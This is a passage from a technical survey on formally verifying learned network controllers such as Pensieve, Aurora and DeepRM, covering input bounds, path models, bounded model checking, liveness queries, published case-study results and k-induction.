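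The bounds on *S* can introduce either mistake. Pensieve's "last bitrate" has only six possible values, so a model that treats it as a continuous range also admits a bitrate of 1,000 kilobits per second, which the player does not offer. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, exclude such inputs with what they call domain constraints, facts about the system that no real input can violate. Users can write these constraints by hand or infer them from the training data. The inferred bounds of a continuous input are its lowest and highest recorded values. Inferring bounds is convenient but risky, because it excludes conditions that never occurred in training, and those conditions are a main reason for verifying the controller.

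Hand-written bounds can be too narrow as well. Kazak and colleagues let latency range from 0 to 100 milliseconds for Custard, so their result does not cover a path with 150 milliseconds of latency, which is common between continents.

### Pensieve's non-linear constraint

Linear constraints cannot exactly express the relationship between throughput, download time and chunk size in Pensieve's history. For example, a chunk holding four seconds of video at 4,300 kilobits per second is 17.2 megabits. If it downloads in two seconds, the throughput is 8.6 megabits per second, and if it takes four seconds, the throughput is 4.3. Halfway between these two points, the download time is three seconds and the throughput is 6.45. This combination is impossible for the same chunk because it would deliver 19.35 megabits, but any set of linear constraints that allows two points also allows every point between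 them.

In 2019, Kazak and colleagues worked around this by running 160 queries for each of two properties. Each query fixed all eight download times and restricted the throughputs to a range realistic for those times.

Fixing the download times is a reasonable way to look for violations. It only removes inputs from consideration, so a realistic counterexample to any of the 160 queries is also a counterexample to the property. But it could not have proved the property, even if all 160 queries had returned UNSAT, because download times vary continuously and 160 combinations leave out almost all of them. Even eight download times with two possible values each would give 256 combinations. Kazak and colleagues acknowledged that they had not considered all possible values.

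A proof would need queries that together cover every possible history. The simplest option is to drop the constraint on chunk sizes. An UNSAT result would then be a valid proof, but the counterexample from a SAT result might be an impossible history. A more precise option is to divide the download times into intervals. A chunk of 17.2 megabits that took between 2 and 2.5 seconds must have had a throughput between 6.88 and 8.6 megabits per second. Boxes built from such intervals cover every possible combination of download time and throughput, along with a few impossible ones. With four intervals for each of the eight download times, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 boxes. At the 2019 average of 40 seconds per query, checking them one by one would take about 30 days per property.

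Solvers that accept products of two variables have removed the technical obstacle, but users still have to include the constraint. For example, Zangooei and colleagues check that Pensieve does not choose a lower bitrate when the measured throughput rises. They raise the throughput and leave all other inputs unchanged, including the download times, which implies that past chunks were larger. Chunks encoded at the same bitrate vary somewhat in size, so a small increase may be realistic, but a large one is not.

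Zangooei and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by arguing that unusual histories do not invalidate a safety proof, and that users can narrow the input ranges if a counterexample looks implausible. The first point is correct, but the second holds only if the narrower ranges exclude nothing that really happens. If a user removes a rare but possible history to eliminate a counterexample, the proof no longer covers that history.

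Whether a combination of inputs counts as impossible also depends on what is being tested. Dethise and colleagues tested whether Pensieve keeps its decision when some measurements take arbitrary values, and they noted that throughput, download time and the previous bitrate depend on one another. But they were studying measurement errors, and a faulty measurement can easily contradict the others, so combinations that break these dependencies are possible.

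### CCAC's model of the network path

whiRL's *T* for Aurora includes no link capacity, buffer, propagation delay or competing traffic. For some properties this hardly matters. Consider the requirement that Aurora should not keep lowering its rate forever when there is no loss and latency is minimal. A run that violates it looks just like a sender on an underused link, so adding a capacity to the model would not rule it out. But it is impossible even to state that Aurora will use at least 80% of the link, because the model contains no link for it to use.

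*Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) introduced CCAC, a tool for answering such questions about hand-written congestion control algorithms. The user writes the algorithm as logical formulas, and CCAC adds a model of the network path and passes everything to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver.

CCAC represents the whole path as one queue followed by a fixed delay. Tokens arrive at the link rate *C*, and each byte that leaves the queue uses up one token. The path may hold packets back even when tokens are available, but no token may wait for more than *D* seconds. If the sender keeps the link busy from the start, the number of bytes *s*(*t*) delivered by time *t* therefore satisfies

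*C*(*t* − *D*) ≤ *s*(*t*) ≤ *Ct*.

On a link of one megabyte per second with *D* = 50 milliseconds, between 0.95 and 1 megabyte must get through in the first second. Within these limits, the solver can choose any delivery pattern, including bursts of up to 50 kilobytes. This covers real network effects such as Wi-Fi equipment sending packets in groups or acknowledgements arriving all at once. The path can drop packets only when the queue at the bottleneck exceeds the buffer, so a sender that almost stops sending cannot keep losing half its packets, as it can in whiRL's model of Aurora.

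CCAC also over-approximates. To keep the problem manageable, it divides time into only one to three steps per propagation delay. Arun and colleagues chose the constraints so that this coarse model allows everything the continuous one does, which means that bounds proved for the coarse model also hold for the continuous one. A counterexample may be spurious, so they inspected the results by hand and found that each corresponded to something a real network could do.

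Arun and colleagues' early models allowed paths on which no algorithm can perform well. In one version, the path could hold a small number of packets forever, so any algorithm would eventually time out. Another version allowed a device that sends in bursts to feed a device with a small buffer, a combination that loses packets whatever the sender does. Such paths exist on the Internet, but the researchers excluded them because including them would have made every interesting theorem false. For the same reason, they kept the link rate constant within each query. The model also assumes a single sender and no reordering of packets.

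A proof from CCAC therefore covers a carefully chosen set of network paths, not the whole Internet. This is a sensible compromise because the set is stated explicitly. The results can depend heavily on which paths are included. When only one element of the path causes irregular delays, CCAC proved that the throughput of the algorithm Copa can fall to 50% of the link's capacity but no lower. With several such elements in a row, it found cases in which throughput was close to zero.

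### Combining a path model with a learned controller

The obvious next step, putting Aurora into CCAC's path model, is difficult because Aurora's update rule and its two ratios all involve products or quotients of unknown quantities, as Pensieve's chunk sizes do. Arun and colleagues avoided some products by choosing units in which the link rate and the propagation delay both equal 1, and replaced another with a lookup table. Similar approximations might work for Aurora, but the solver would also have to handle a copy of the neural network for every decision.

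Unlike CCAC, diffRL, a recent method for verifying learned controllers by Zangooei and colleagues, has no path model. It checks single decisions over every state in a given range, so the result holds no matter how the network produced that state. This avoids the need for *T*, but diffRL therefore cannot show how a series of decisions affects throughput or delay.

*CCLab* (2026), which tests congestion controllers under adversarial conditions, describes Canopy, a system that aims to guarantee robustness and performance by building formal verification into a learned controller's training. Checking the controller during training can improve it, but a performance guarantee depends on what the check assumes about the network, whether it is done during or after training.

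## Searching for violations over a fixed number of steps

A transition relation defines a graph, with states as points and possible steps as arrows. On a finite graph, Eliyahu and colleagues note, standard algorithms can search for a reachable bad state in time polynomial in the graph's size. Aurora's graph has infinitely many states, so Verily and whiRL instead use bounded model checking, which checks whether any run of *k* states violates the property, for a chosen number *k*.

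The technique comes from hardware design. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced it in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. They wrote out *k* steps of a circuit as one logical formula, which a solver can satisfy only if a violation of that length exists. Starting with a small *k* and raising it finds a shortest violation first, which is the easiest for an engineer to understand. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) reports that most of the relevant companies adopted the method within three years. It typically outperformed older methods for runs of up to 60 to 80 clock cycles. Companies used it alongside those methods because in most realistic cases it could find errors but not prove their absence.

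### Joining copies of the network

Marabou accepts one network, one condition *P* and one condition *Q*. To check *k* decisions, whiRL places *k* copies of the controller side by side in one larger network. For Aurora and *k* = 3, this network has 90 inputs, 144 hidden neurons and three outputs. The copies have the same weights and are linked only by *P*, which requires the first copy's inputs to form an initial state and each later copy's inputs to form a state that can follow the previous one. Because the next state may depend on the controller's action, *P* has to refer to outputs as well as inputs, which Marabou allows. *Q* describes the violation.

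Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with three copies of the toy network and the property that its output stays below 10. The intended *P* keeps all six inputs between −1 and 1 and applies the toy environment's two rules from each step to the next, so each input rises by at most ½ after a positive output and otherwise falls by at most ½. *Q* is the condition "*y*₁ ≥ 10 or *y*₂ ≥ 10 or *y*₃ ≥ 10", where *yᵢ* is the output at step *i*. The printed *P* mixes up inputs, as noted earlier, and also gives the *i*-th input an upper bound of *i* instead of 1, so the sixth input could be as large as 6. Neither error changes the answer, because the earlier proof that the output never exceeds 4 did not use the input ranges and so holds for any inputs.

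### The safety formula

Let *I*(*s*) mean that *s* is an initial state and *B*(*s*) that it is a bad one. With ∃ for "there exist", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the query for a safety property is

∃ *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ: *I*(*s*₁) ∧ *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (*B*(*s*₁) ∨ … ∨ *B*(*s*ₖ)).

In words, there are *k* states such that the first is initial, each later state can follow the one before it, and at least one of the *k* states is bad. A run of *k* states has *k* decisions but *k* − 1 transitions, which is why Kazak and colleagues describe *k* = 2 as a path of length 1.

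Some later work uses the negation of the formula above, which is true exactly when the search for a violation returns UNSAT. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), for example, requires every run of *k* states that starts in *I* and follows *T* to have the desired output at each step. *Q* stands for the desired behaviour in that paper and for the violation in whiRL.

The toy network shows how the answer can change with *k*. Suppose that every run starts at (1, 1) and that a state is bad if the output is positive. The following run violates the property at its fourth state:

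| State | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −18 |
| 2 | (½, ½) | −9 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | −3 |
| 4 | (−½, −½) | 3 |

No shorter run violates the property. The output at (1, 1) is negative, so the inputs fall by at most ½ and stay at or above ½. The output is still negative for these inputs, so both inputs are at least 0 after the next step. Neuron *a* is then at least 1. If neuron *c* is off, the output is −2*d*, which cannot be positive. If *c* is on, the output is at most 4 − 5*a*, which is −1 or less. A solver would therefore return UNSAT for *k* = 1, 2 and 3, and SAT for *k* = 4.

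### What the two answers guarantee

A SAT answer includes all *k* states, so an engineer can follow the whole run. The run is a real violation if *T* is exact, but it may be spurious if *T* is an over-approximation.

An UNSAT answer means that no run of *k* states from an initial state contains a bad state, but it gives no information about longer runs. In the toy example, an engineer who stopped at *k* = 3 would have seen three UNSAT answers even though the property is false.

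The formula can also miss violations, because it requires a run of exactly *k* states and some runs end earlier. For example, if a video has three chunks left, no run of ten downloads can start there, so a query with *k* = 10 alone would miss a bad decision on the last chunk. Biere and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that every state has a successor. Checking every value of *k* from 1 upwards also avoids it, and Kazak and colleagues recommend starting with small values anyway because small queries take less computation.

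Every finite system has a bound, called the completeness threshold, beyond which no new kind of violation can appear. UNSAT answers up to that bound are a full proof, but the bound may be too large to be useful. A 30-bit counter that starts at zero needs more than a billion steps to reach its last value, so any practical search would miss a fault in that state. Aurora's inputs are real numbers, so it has infinitely many states and may have no such bound.

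A bounded search also covers every possible run if all runs end within *k* steps. For Pensieve, that is realistic only with very short videos. A ten-minute video split into four-second chunks takes about 150 decisions, while Eliyahu and colleagues searched at most ten steps in any query.

For a safety property, a check at *k* = 1 covers runs of all lengths if every state in *S* may be initial, because any bad state is then itself a violating run of length one. This applies to Aurora. A larger *k* adds computation but no information. For example, Eliyahu and colleagues don't restrict where runs start for the toy property "the output stays below 10", so a single copy of the network would have been enough to check it.

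In the slides for their 2021 talk on whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues say that bounded model checking cannot prove any property. That is fair for most properties that involve several decisions, but too sweeping in general, because the method can prove some properties when every state counts as initial. In that case, however, the solver can choose a history that the controller's own earlier decisions would never have produced. An UNSAT answer is therefore very strong, but a SAT answer may describe a situation that never arises.

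### The cycle formula for liveness properties

For a liveness property, the solver searches for a loop without a good state. With *G*(*s*) for "*s* is good" and ¬ for "not", the query is

∃ *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ: *I*(*s*₁) ∧ *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*s*₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*s*ₖ) ∧ (*s*ₖ = *s*₁ ∨ … ∨ *s*ₖ = *s*ₖ₋₁).

This means that some run of *k* states starts from an initial state, contains no good state, and ends in a state that appeared earlier in the run.

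If runs of the toy network can start anywhere, the property "the output eventually stops being positive" fails. A good state is one with an output of zero or less. The input (−0.4, −1) gives an output of 4, so each input may stay the same or rise by at most ½. The state (−0.4, −1) can therefore follow itself, and this single-state loop violates the property at *k* = 2.

Whether this loop is a real violation depends on what the relation was meant to describe. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the environment reacts to a positive output by increasing the inputs, but their constraints also let the inputs stay the same. If the real environment always increases them, the loop is spurious.

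Kazak and colleagues searched for the same kind of loop in Custard. They asked for a history in which the sending rate and latency are constant, packets arrive as fast as the sender transmits them, nothing is lost, and the output leaves the rate unchanged. If the sender is alone on a link with spare capacity, the next measurements will match the previous ones, so the state repeats and Custard never uses the spare capacity. UNSAT at *k* = 2 rules out only loops in which a single state repeats. A loop that alternates between two low rates would appear only at *k* = 3, because the run has to visit both states and return to the first.

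Loops are easier to search for than the size of the joined network suggests. When a state recurs after *p* steps, its sliding history has shifted by *p* places but is unchanged, so the history must repeat every *p* entries. For a loop of one state, all ten of Aurora's intervals must be identical, which leaves three free numbers. For a loop of two states, the intervals alternate between two sets of measurements, which leaves six. At *k* = 2, both copies of the network receive the same input, so the query is no harder than one about a single decision.

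Biere and colleagues give a small hardware example with the same structure. A three-bit register is supposed to empty by shifting in a zero at each step, but a fault makes it shift in a one instead. Once all three bits are ones, they never change.

### Endless runs without a loop

Biere and colleagues worked with finite systems, where an endless run must eventually return to an earlier state. So every false liveness property in such a system has a violation that loops, and a search with a large enough *k* will find it. This argument fails when states are made of real numbers, because a run can then go on forever without returning to an earlier state. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that bounded model checking cannot detect violations that never repeat a state.

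A slight change to the toy environment produces a violation that never repeats a state. Suppose that after a positive output both inputs must rise by some amount, however small. Starting from (−0.4, −1), each input could rise by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on. Each input's total rise never reaches 0.2, and the output stays above 3 forever. The property is false, but the cycle formula is UNSAT for every *k* because no state recurs.

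Suppose instead that each input must rise by at least ¼ until it reaches 1. After at most four rises, both inputs are at least 0, where the output is never positive, so the property is true. The cycle formula is again UNSAT for every *k*, so it does not distinguish the environment in which the controller is stuck from the one in which it is not.

This matters for real controllers because network measurements are noisy. A sender that keeps its rate too low for hours would almost never record exactly the same ten latencies twice. The cycle formula can still find the problem if the model also allows an idealised version of the run that repeats exactly, as Aurora's permissive *T* often does. But an UNSAT result does not show that the sender will eventually speed up.

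### Bounded liveness

Pensieve's counter of remaining chunks rules out loops altogether. Ignoring the counter when comparing states would not be a valid fix, because the network receives it as an input and may decide differently when it changes. Eliyahu and colleagues use a deadline instead:

∃ *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ: *I*(*s*₁) ∧ *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*s*ₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*s*ₖ).

In words, there is a run of *k* states, starting from an initial state, in which none of states *l* through *k* is good. The user chooses *l*. With *l* = 1 the whole run is checked, and with *l* = 3 the first two states are ignored.

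In the toy environment where inputs rise by at least ¼, with runs starting at (−1, −1) and *l* = 1, the slowest run produces the outputs 1, 2, 3, 2 and −3. The query is SAT up to *k* = 4 and UNSAT at *k* = 5, so the output always stops being positive by the fifth state. If the inputs may rise by arbitrarily small amounts, the query stays SAT however large *k* becomes, so the deadline distinguishes the two environments, which the cycle formula does not.

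In a safety query, a larger *k* gives a violation more chances to occur. Here it gives the controller more time to reach a good state, so for a fixed *l*, UNSAT at one value of *k* implies UNSAT at all larger values. An UNSAT result is therefore a complete proof that the controller meets this deadline from the chosen initial states.

The choice of deadline is then part of the requirement. A SAT answer at *k* = 8 means that the controller can go eight steps without doing the right thing, though it may still do so later. Someone who knows the system has to decide whether eight steps is too long. Eliyahu and colleagues note that the formula defines neither a liveness property, since it concerns finite runs, nor a safety property in their narrow sense, since no single state has to be bad.

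### How the cost grows

Verifying *t* decisions of a network with *n* ReLUs means verifying *t* · *n* ReLUs, so the worst case rises from 2ⁿ combinations of cases to 2ᵗⁿ. For the toy network, the four decisions in the table above give 65,536 combinations instead of 16. For Aurora, each step multiplies the total by 281 trillion, so two steps give about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations.

Solvers rarely come near the worst case, because most combinations contradict the constraints and drop out early. The overlap between consecutive histories also helps a great deal. Amir and colleagues enforce it in whiRL 2.0 and tighten the bounds on the neurons before the search. The growth is still steep, however. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) still call scalability the dominant bottleneck for properties that span several steps. They classify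 Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT as tools for single decisions, and they find no standard benchmarks for longer runs. There are therefore competition results for single queries, but no comparable results that show how many steps today's best solvers can handle.

Kazak and colleagues wrote in 2019 that checking *k* = 2 is often enough to find counterexamples. They left larger values to future work, so their results cannot show how many violations appear only in longer runs.

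They also hoped for incremental solvers, which would reuse the work done for a small *k* when *k* grows, but at the time they knew of none for neural networks. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) has since added a form of reuse to Marabou. Whenever the solver finds that some combination of neurons being on or off is impossible, it stores the combination and skips it in later queries. This made a series of related queries up to 1.9 times faster.

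The method does not yet do what Kazak and colleagues wanted. Its correctness proof requires the later query to be about the same network, with conditions at least as strict. Raising *k* adds another copy of the network, and for a safety property it also loosens *Q*, because the new state may be the bad one. A combination that the initial condition and transitions alone rule out would remain impossible, but one that the solver discarded only because none of the first *k* states could be bad might become possible. Elsaleh and colleagues tested the method on three other tasks, such as finding how far an input can change before the network's decision changes, and none involves adding steps.

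Some tools avoid the joined network by computing a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then using that set as the starting point for the next step. They need only one copy of the network at a time. The argument for the first three states of the toy run worked this way, with both inputs first at or above ½ and then at or above 0. Marzari and colleagues point out, however, that each set is slightly too large and the excess accumulates from step to step. After enough steps, the set may include bad states that no real run can reach, and the tool then cannot prove the property even if it is true.

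## What the case studies of 2019 and 2021 found

Kazak and colleagues checked seven properties with Verily in 2019, and Eliyahu and colleagues checked ten with whiRL in 2021. Eleven of the 17 checks ended in a counterexample. Each result applies to only one set of trained weights, which in several cases belonged to a modified version of the published system. The results do not carry over to controllers trained since.

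### Verily's results in 2019

Kazak and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. They used the released networks for DeepRM and Pensieve and a version of Custard they had retrained with ReLU. Their rules for DeepRM apply to a cluster with ten units of processor time and ten of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step, and a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 steps. All the searches used *k* = 2.

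| Property | Situation | Required action | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM A1 | half of each resource in use, five small jobs in the queue | start one of the jobs | fails | a few seconds |
| DeepRM A2 | nothing in use, one large job in the queue | start the job | holds | a few seconds |
| DeepRM B1 | everything in use, five small jobs in the queue | wait | fails | a few seconds |
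| DeepRM B2 | everything in use, five large jobs in the queue | wait | fails | a few seconds |
| Pensieve A | one chunk left, buffer quite full, recent chunks at the highest bitrate and each downloaded in under 4 s | choose the highest bitrate | fails | 160 queries of about 40 s |
| Pensieve B | less than 4 s in the buffer, recent chunks at the lowest bitrate and each downloaded in over 4 s | choose the lowest bitrate | fails | 160 queries of about 40 s |
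| Custard | constant rate and latency, no loss | change the rate | holds | about 1 minute |

The failure of A1 is the most serious of DeepRM's three. Half the cluster is free and all five jobs would fit at once, yet in some states the network waits. The failures of B1 and B2 may matter less in practice, because a full cluster cannot start a job whatever the network outputs. The harm depends on how the surrounding program handles an impossible request.

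DeepRM's state is an image, and infinitely many combinations of values can represent the same level of use. Kazak and colleagues fixed the jobs and the backlog and let only these values vary, which explains the short run times. They found that certain values can trigger a bad decision even when every other input stays the same. If the running scheduler never produces those values, counterexamples that depend on them are spurious. Even so, the finding is a good reason to remove inputs that serve only to visualise the system.

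The proof of A2 is narrow for the same reason. It covers only a job of one exact size, with a fixed backlog, in an empty cluster. A job that needs nine of the ten units would need a separate query. An empty cluster also has no running jobs, so the solver probably had few or no values to vary. That may be why A2 was the only one of the four rules to hold.

Pensieve A requires the highest of six bitrates, so choosing even the second highest violates it. But in 55 of the counterexamples, Pensieve chose the lowest bitrate, although it had just downloaded a series of chunks at the highest one without difficulty. Each of the 160 queries returns at most one counterexample, so this happened in about a third of the queries. This fraction does not measure how often viewers would see such a choice, because a solver searches for violations regardless of how likely they are.

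For Custard, the solver returned UNSAT, so there is no steady state in which the controller leaves its rate unchanged. The query allowed rates up to a billion megabits per second, far more than any link can carry. Kazak and colleagues also let the sending and arrival rates differ slightly, and again found no counterexample. Their conclusion that the result implied "the system's correctness" is too strong.

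A ReLU network is a continuous function, so its output cannot change sign without passing through zero. The steady states in this query form one connected region, because a rate and a latency are enough to describe each of them. The UNSAT answer means that the output is never zero in that region, so Custard either raises its rate in every steady state or lowers it in every steady state. Always lowering it would be worse than getting stuck. Custard came close to full capacity in its developers' simulator, so it is much more likely to raise its rate, but the verified property holds in both cases. Running the network once on any steady state would show which is true.

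### whiRL's results in 2021

Eliyahu and colleagues ran whiRL on a single thread of a server processor. Two situations recur in their Aurora properties, "excellent conditions" and "heavy loss". In both, the latency gradient is between −0.01 and 0.01 and the latency ratio is between 1.00 and 1.01 in all ten intervals. The sending ratio is exactly 1 (no loss) in excellent conditions and at least 2 (half the packets or more lost) in heavy loss.

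| Property | What counts as a violation | Result | Bound | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora 1 | a loop with excellent conditions in which the output is always 0 | none found | *k* ≤ 10 | seconds |
| Aurora 2 | a loop with excellent conditions in which the output is never positive | fails | *k* = 2 | seconds |
| Aurora 3 | a state with heavy loss and an output of 0 or more | fails | *k* = 1 | seconds |
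| Aurora 4 | a loop with heavy loss in which the output is always 0 or more | none found | *k* ≤ 8 | seconds to hours; no answer after 24 hours for *k* = 9 and 10 |
| Pensieve 1 | *k* decisions in a row for the lowest bitrate, with at least 4 s in the buffer and downloads under 4 s | fails | every *k* from 2 to 8 | seconds to about an hour |
| Pensieve 2 | *k* decisions in a row for a higher bitrate, with 4 s in the buffer and downloads over 4 s | none found | every *k* from 2 to 8 | seconds to about an hour |
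| DeepRM 1–4 | the wrong action in the situations of A1, A2, B1 and B2 | three fail, one holds | *k* = 1 | several seconds each |

Aurora's property 1 is easy to satisfy, because only an output of exactly zero counts as being stuck. Suppose the damping constant α is 0.01, as in Custard, and the network always outputs 0.001. The sender then raises its rate by 0.001 per cent per interval and needs about 69,000 intervals to double it, so nobody using the link would be able to tell it from a stuck sender.

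The counterexample to property 2 is much more troubling. Under excellent conditions, the sender keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there. Before accepting this result, an engineer would want to know whether the loop could occur on a real link. By the cycle formula, a single state repeats at *k* = 2, so the latency gradient and latency ratio are the same in every interval. Some of these states could not last. For example, if the gradient is always −0.01, latency keeps falling, so the ratio cannot remain at 1.01.

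The result for property 1 helps to settle this, because it implies that the output is never zero in a steady state with excellent conditions. By the continuity argument, the output then has the same sign in all of these states, and the counterexample to property 2 shows that this sign is negative. The network must therefore also slow down in the most ordinary case, with constant minimal latency and no loss, which can certainly occur.

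Eliyahu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and there are two reasons for caution. First, they elsewhere describe a cycle of length 2 as one that alternates between two sets of measurements, and if their *k* = 2 refers to such a cycle, the conclusion does not follow. Second, they report that the retrained network earned rewards similar to the original's, which would be surprising if it gave up its bandwidth on every quiet link. Anyone with the network could check by running it once on the ordinary case.

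For property 3, the solver found a history of high and fluctuating loss for which the output is 0, so the sender keeps its rate. An output of 0 only just breaks the rule. A second query that requires an output of at least 0.1 or 0.5 would show whether Aurora ever speeds up substantially while losing half its packets. Speeding up under heavy loss makes congestion worse for everyone on the link, which is a more serious fault than failing to slow down for one interval.

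Property 4 concerns the same heavy loss but forbids only loops in which the sender never slows down. The absence of violations up to *k* = 8 is somewhat reassuring, because it means the sender lowers its rate at least once in every loop within that bound. But one decrease may not stop the rate from growing overall. A loop at *k* = 8 can contain seven different states, and a sender that raised its rate by 1% in six of them and lowered it by 1% in the seventh would satisfy the property while its rate grew by about 5% each time through the loop.

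The run times for property 4 rose from seconds at *k* ≤ 3 to minutes at *k* = 4 to 6 and hours at *k* = 7 and 8. Property 1 took only seconds even at *k* = 10, although its queries use just as many copies of the same network. This is probably because property 1 fixes every sending ratio at 1 and every output at 0, while property 4 sets no upper limit on the sending ratios and allows any output from 0 upwards. The Pensieve results are further evidence that the number of neurons is a poor guide to run time. Eight copies of Pensieve have 3,072 neurons and eight copies of Aurora only 384, yet the Pensieve queries at *k* = 8 finished in about an hour. Those queries start from a nearly empty history, so the solver has far fewer values to vary.

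For Pensieve's property 1, each counterexample describes a complete short video, which lasts 12 seconds at *k* = 2 and 36 seconds at *k* = 8. Pensieve requests every chunk after the first at the lowest bitrate, even though Eliyahu and colleagues write that the inputs showed higher bitrates were possible and appropriate.

However, the property does not require this. A four-second chunk at 300 kilobits per second contains 1.2 megabits. If it downloads in 3.9 seconds, it satisfies the condition "under four seconds", but the throughput is only about 308 kilobits per second. A chunk at the next bitrate, 750 kilobits per second, would then take almost ten seconds to download and could freeze the picture, so the lowest bitrate is the right choice. A stricter condition, such as downloads of under one second, would make any violation a clear mistake.

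Property 2 is weak in a different way, because Pensieve can satisfy it by choosing the lowest bitrate just once during the run. On a very slow network, a controller could choose the highest bitrate for seven chunks out of eight and still pass. Eliyahu and colleagues also fixed either the throughputs or the download times in each Pensieve query, so the UNSAT answers cover only histories with those values. They do not prove that Pensieve behaves well in every run with a nearly empty buffer and slow downloads.

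### Where the published results conflict

The 2021 paper is inconsistent about which DeepRM property held. Eliyahu and colleagues write that whiRL verified property 1 and that properties 2, 3 and 4 failed. They then explain that DeepRM will start a single large waiting job when all resources are free, but this is property 2. Property 1 concerns five small jobs and a half-empty cluster.

Of the two rules, only the large-job rule held in 2019, which suggests that the description is right and the number is wrong. But Kazak and colleagues checked the released network, while Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own variant, so the evidence doesn't settle which rule held in 2021. The results for the other two rules were consistent, with DeepRM trying to start jobs in a full cluster in both years.

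The two papers also give different bounds for DeepRM, *k* = 2 in 2019 and *k* = 1 in 2021. This makes no practical difference, because each rule concerns a single state.

The 2019 study found that Pensieve could violate its rule for poor conditions, while the 2021 study found no violation. These results are compatible because the rule had changed. In 2019, Pensieve had to choose the lowest bitrate immediately after a full history of slow downloads. In 2021, it had to do so at some point in the first *k* decisions of a video. A controller that makes one bad choice and then corrects it satisfies only the second rule. The network had also changed, since Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own copy for the 2021 study.

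The two studies also set the buffer level differently, which casts some doubt on the failure found in 2019. Kazak and colleagues required the buffer to hold less than four seconds of video, while Eliyahu and colleagues set it to exactly four. If the player requests each chunk as soon as the previous one arrives, four seconds is the lowest level that can occur when Pensieve decides. Read literally, the 2019 condition describes only states that such a player never reaches, and the counterexamples would be spurious. A network that behaves badly at 3.9 seconds may well do so at 4, but the 2019 queries do not establish this.

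Eliyahu and colleagues later wrote that the 2019 results amounted to one-shot verification. Much the same is true of more than half the 2021 results. The four DeepRM rules and Aurora's property 3 concern one state, and the violation of Aurora's property 2 at *k* = 2 is a single repeated state if *k* means the same there as in the formula. Searching over several steps mattered for Aurora's properties 1 and 4 and for the two Pensieve properties. Of these four, only Pensieve's property 1 failed. The case studies therefore contain only one clear example of a fault that involves several different states, which is too few to tell how common such faults are.

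### Checking properties during training

Developers of ordinary software often agree on acceptance tests that a program must pass before release. Eliyahu and colleagues proposed using verified properties in the same way. The developer runs the solver at intervals during training and stops when the network satisfies every property. These checks are useful because a rising reward does not show whether the network has learned any particular rule.

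The idea was tried on Aurora over seven training episodes and on Pensieve over ten. Aurora's properties 1 and 4 already held after the first episode, within the bounds of the search, while properties 2 and 3 never held. The Pensieve property that held at the end also first held very early. Neither controller would have passed the acceptance test.

These results are still useful to a developer. If a property fails after each of the first seven episodes, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help, and changing the reward or the training data makes more sense. For Aurora, the checks for all four properties take at most minutes at *k* ≤ 6, so a developer could run them after every episode and save the longer searches for the final network.

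Eliyahu and colleagues suggested that the reward functions explain the pattern. Both impose very high penalties in certain situations, such as a frozen picture in Pensieve, and the neural networks may quickly learn to avoid these while failing to learn other rules even after long training. The researchers had offered a similar hypothesis for Pensieve's final results. Choosing too high a bitrate on a slow connection brings a heavy penalty, while choosing too low a bitrate on a fast one only forgoes some reward. They thought a stronger incentive to use the available bandwidth might improve the result for property 1.

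The explanation fits Pensieve well but only partly fits Aurora. Aurora's reward penalises packet loss, so the network should have learned early to slow down under heavy loss. It learned property 4 but not property 3, although both concern the same situation. Perhaps the training links rarely produced ten intervals in a row with such heavy and irregular loss. Property 1 doesn't fit the explanation either, because a sender that keeps a constant rate on an idle link incurs no large penalty.

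Training may also have contributed little to some of the early successes. A network that always lowers the rate satisfies properties 1, 3 and 4, and a network with random weights might happen to satisfy some of them. Checking the untrained network would have shown which properties it already satisfied.

In 2026, Zangooei and colleagues tested Pensieve at six points in training, from an untrained network with random weights to one trained for 150,000 steps. At each point, they checked whether a small rise in measured throughput could make the network choose a much lower bitrate. In the larger of their two networks, violations became rarer with training, but a few remained at the end. Some queries that the solvers had proved safe at one point became unsafe after further training.

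This last finding limits the use of verification as an acceptance test. A proof applies only to the weights that the solver examined, and every training update changes them, so a developer who trains the network further after it passes has to run all the checks again. This is true even though the properties that appeared early in the 2021 study also held at the end.

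## Proofs that hold for runs of any length

A bounded search that finds no violation in runs of ten states does not rule out one in a run of eleven. Amir and colleagues added k-induction to whiRL 2.0 to rule out violations in runs of any length. The method searches the whole state space for certain sequences of *k* states, including sequences that start where no run begins. If no such sequence exists, none can occur at any point in a run, however long.

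### Induction for safety properties

Mathematical induction proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first number and showing that it carries over from each number to the next. k-induction does the same for the states of a run, with two queries. The base case is a bounded search, which has to show that runs of up to *k* states from an initial state contain no bad state. The induction step is the query

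∃ *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ₊₁: *T*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ, *s*ₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬*B*(*s*₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬*B*(*s*ₖ) ∧ *B*(*s*ₖ₊₁).

The formula describes *k* consecutive states that are not bad, followed by one that is. It does not include the initial condition *I*, so the sequence can start anywhere in *S*.

If the solver returns UNSAT for both queries, no run reaches a bad state. If some run did, at least *k* states would come before its first bad state, because the base case rules out bad states in the first *k* positions. None of these earlier states would be bad, so the last *k* of them, followed by the bad state, would satisfy the query for the induction step, which has no solution.

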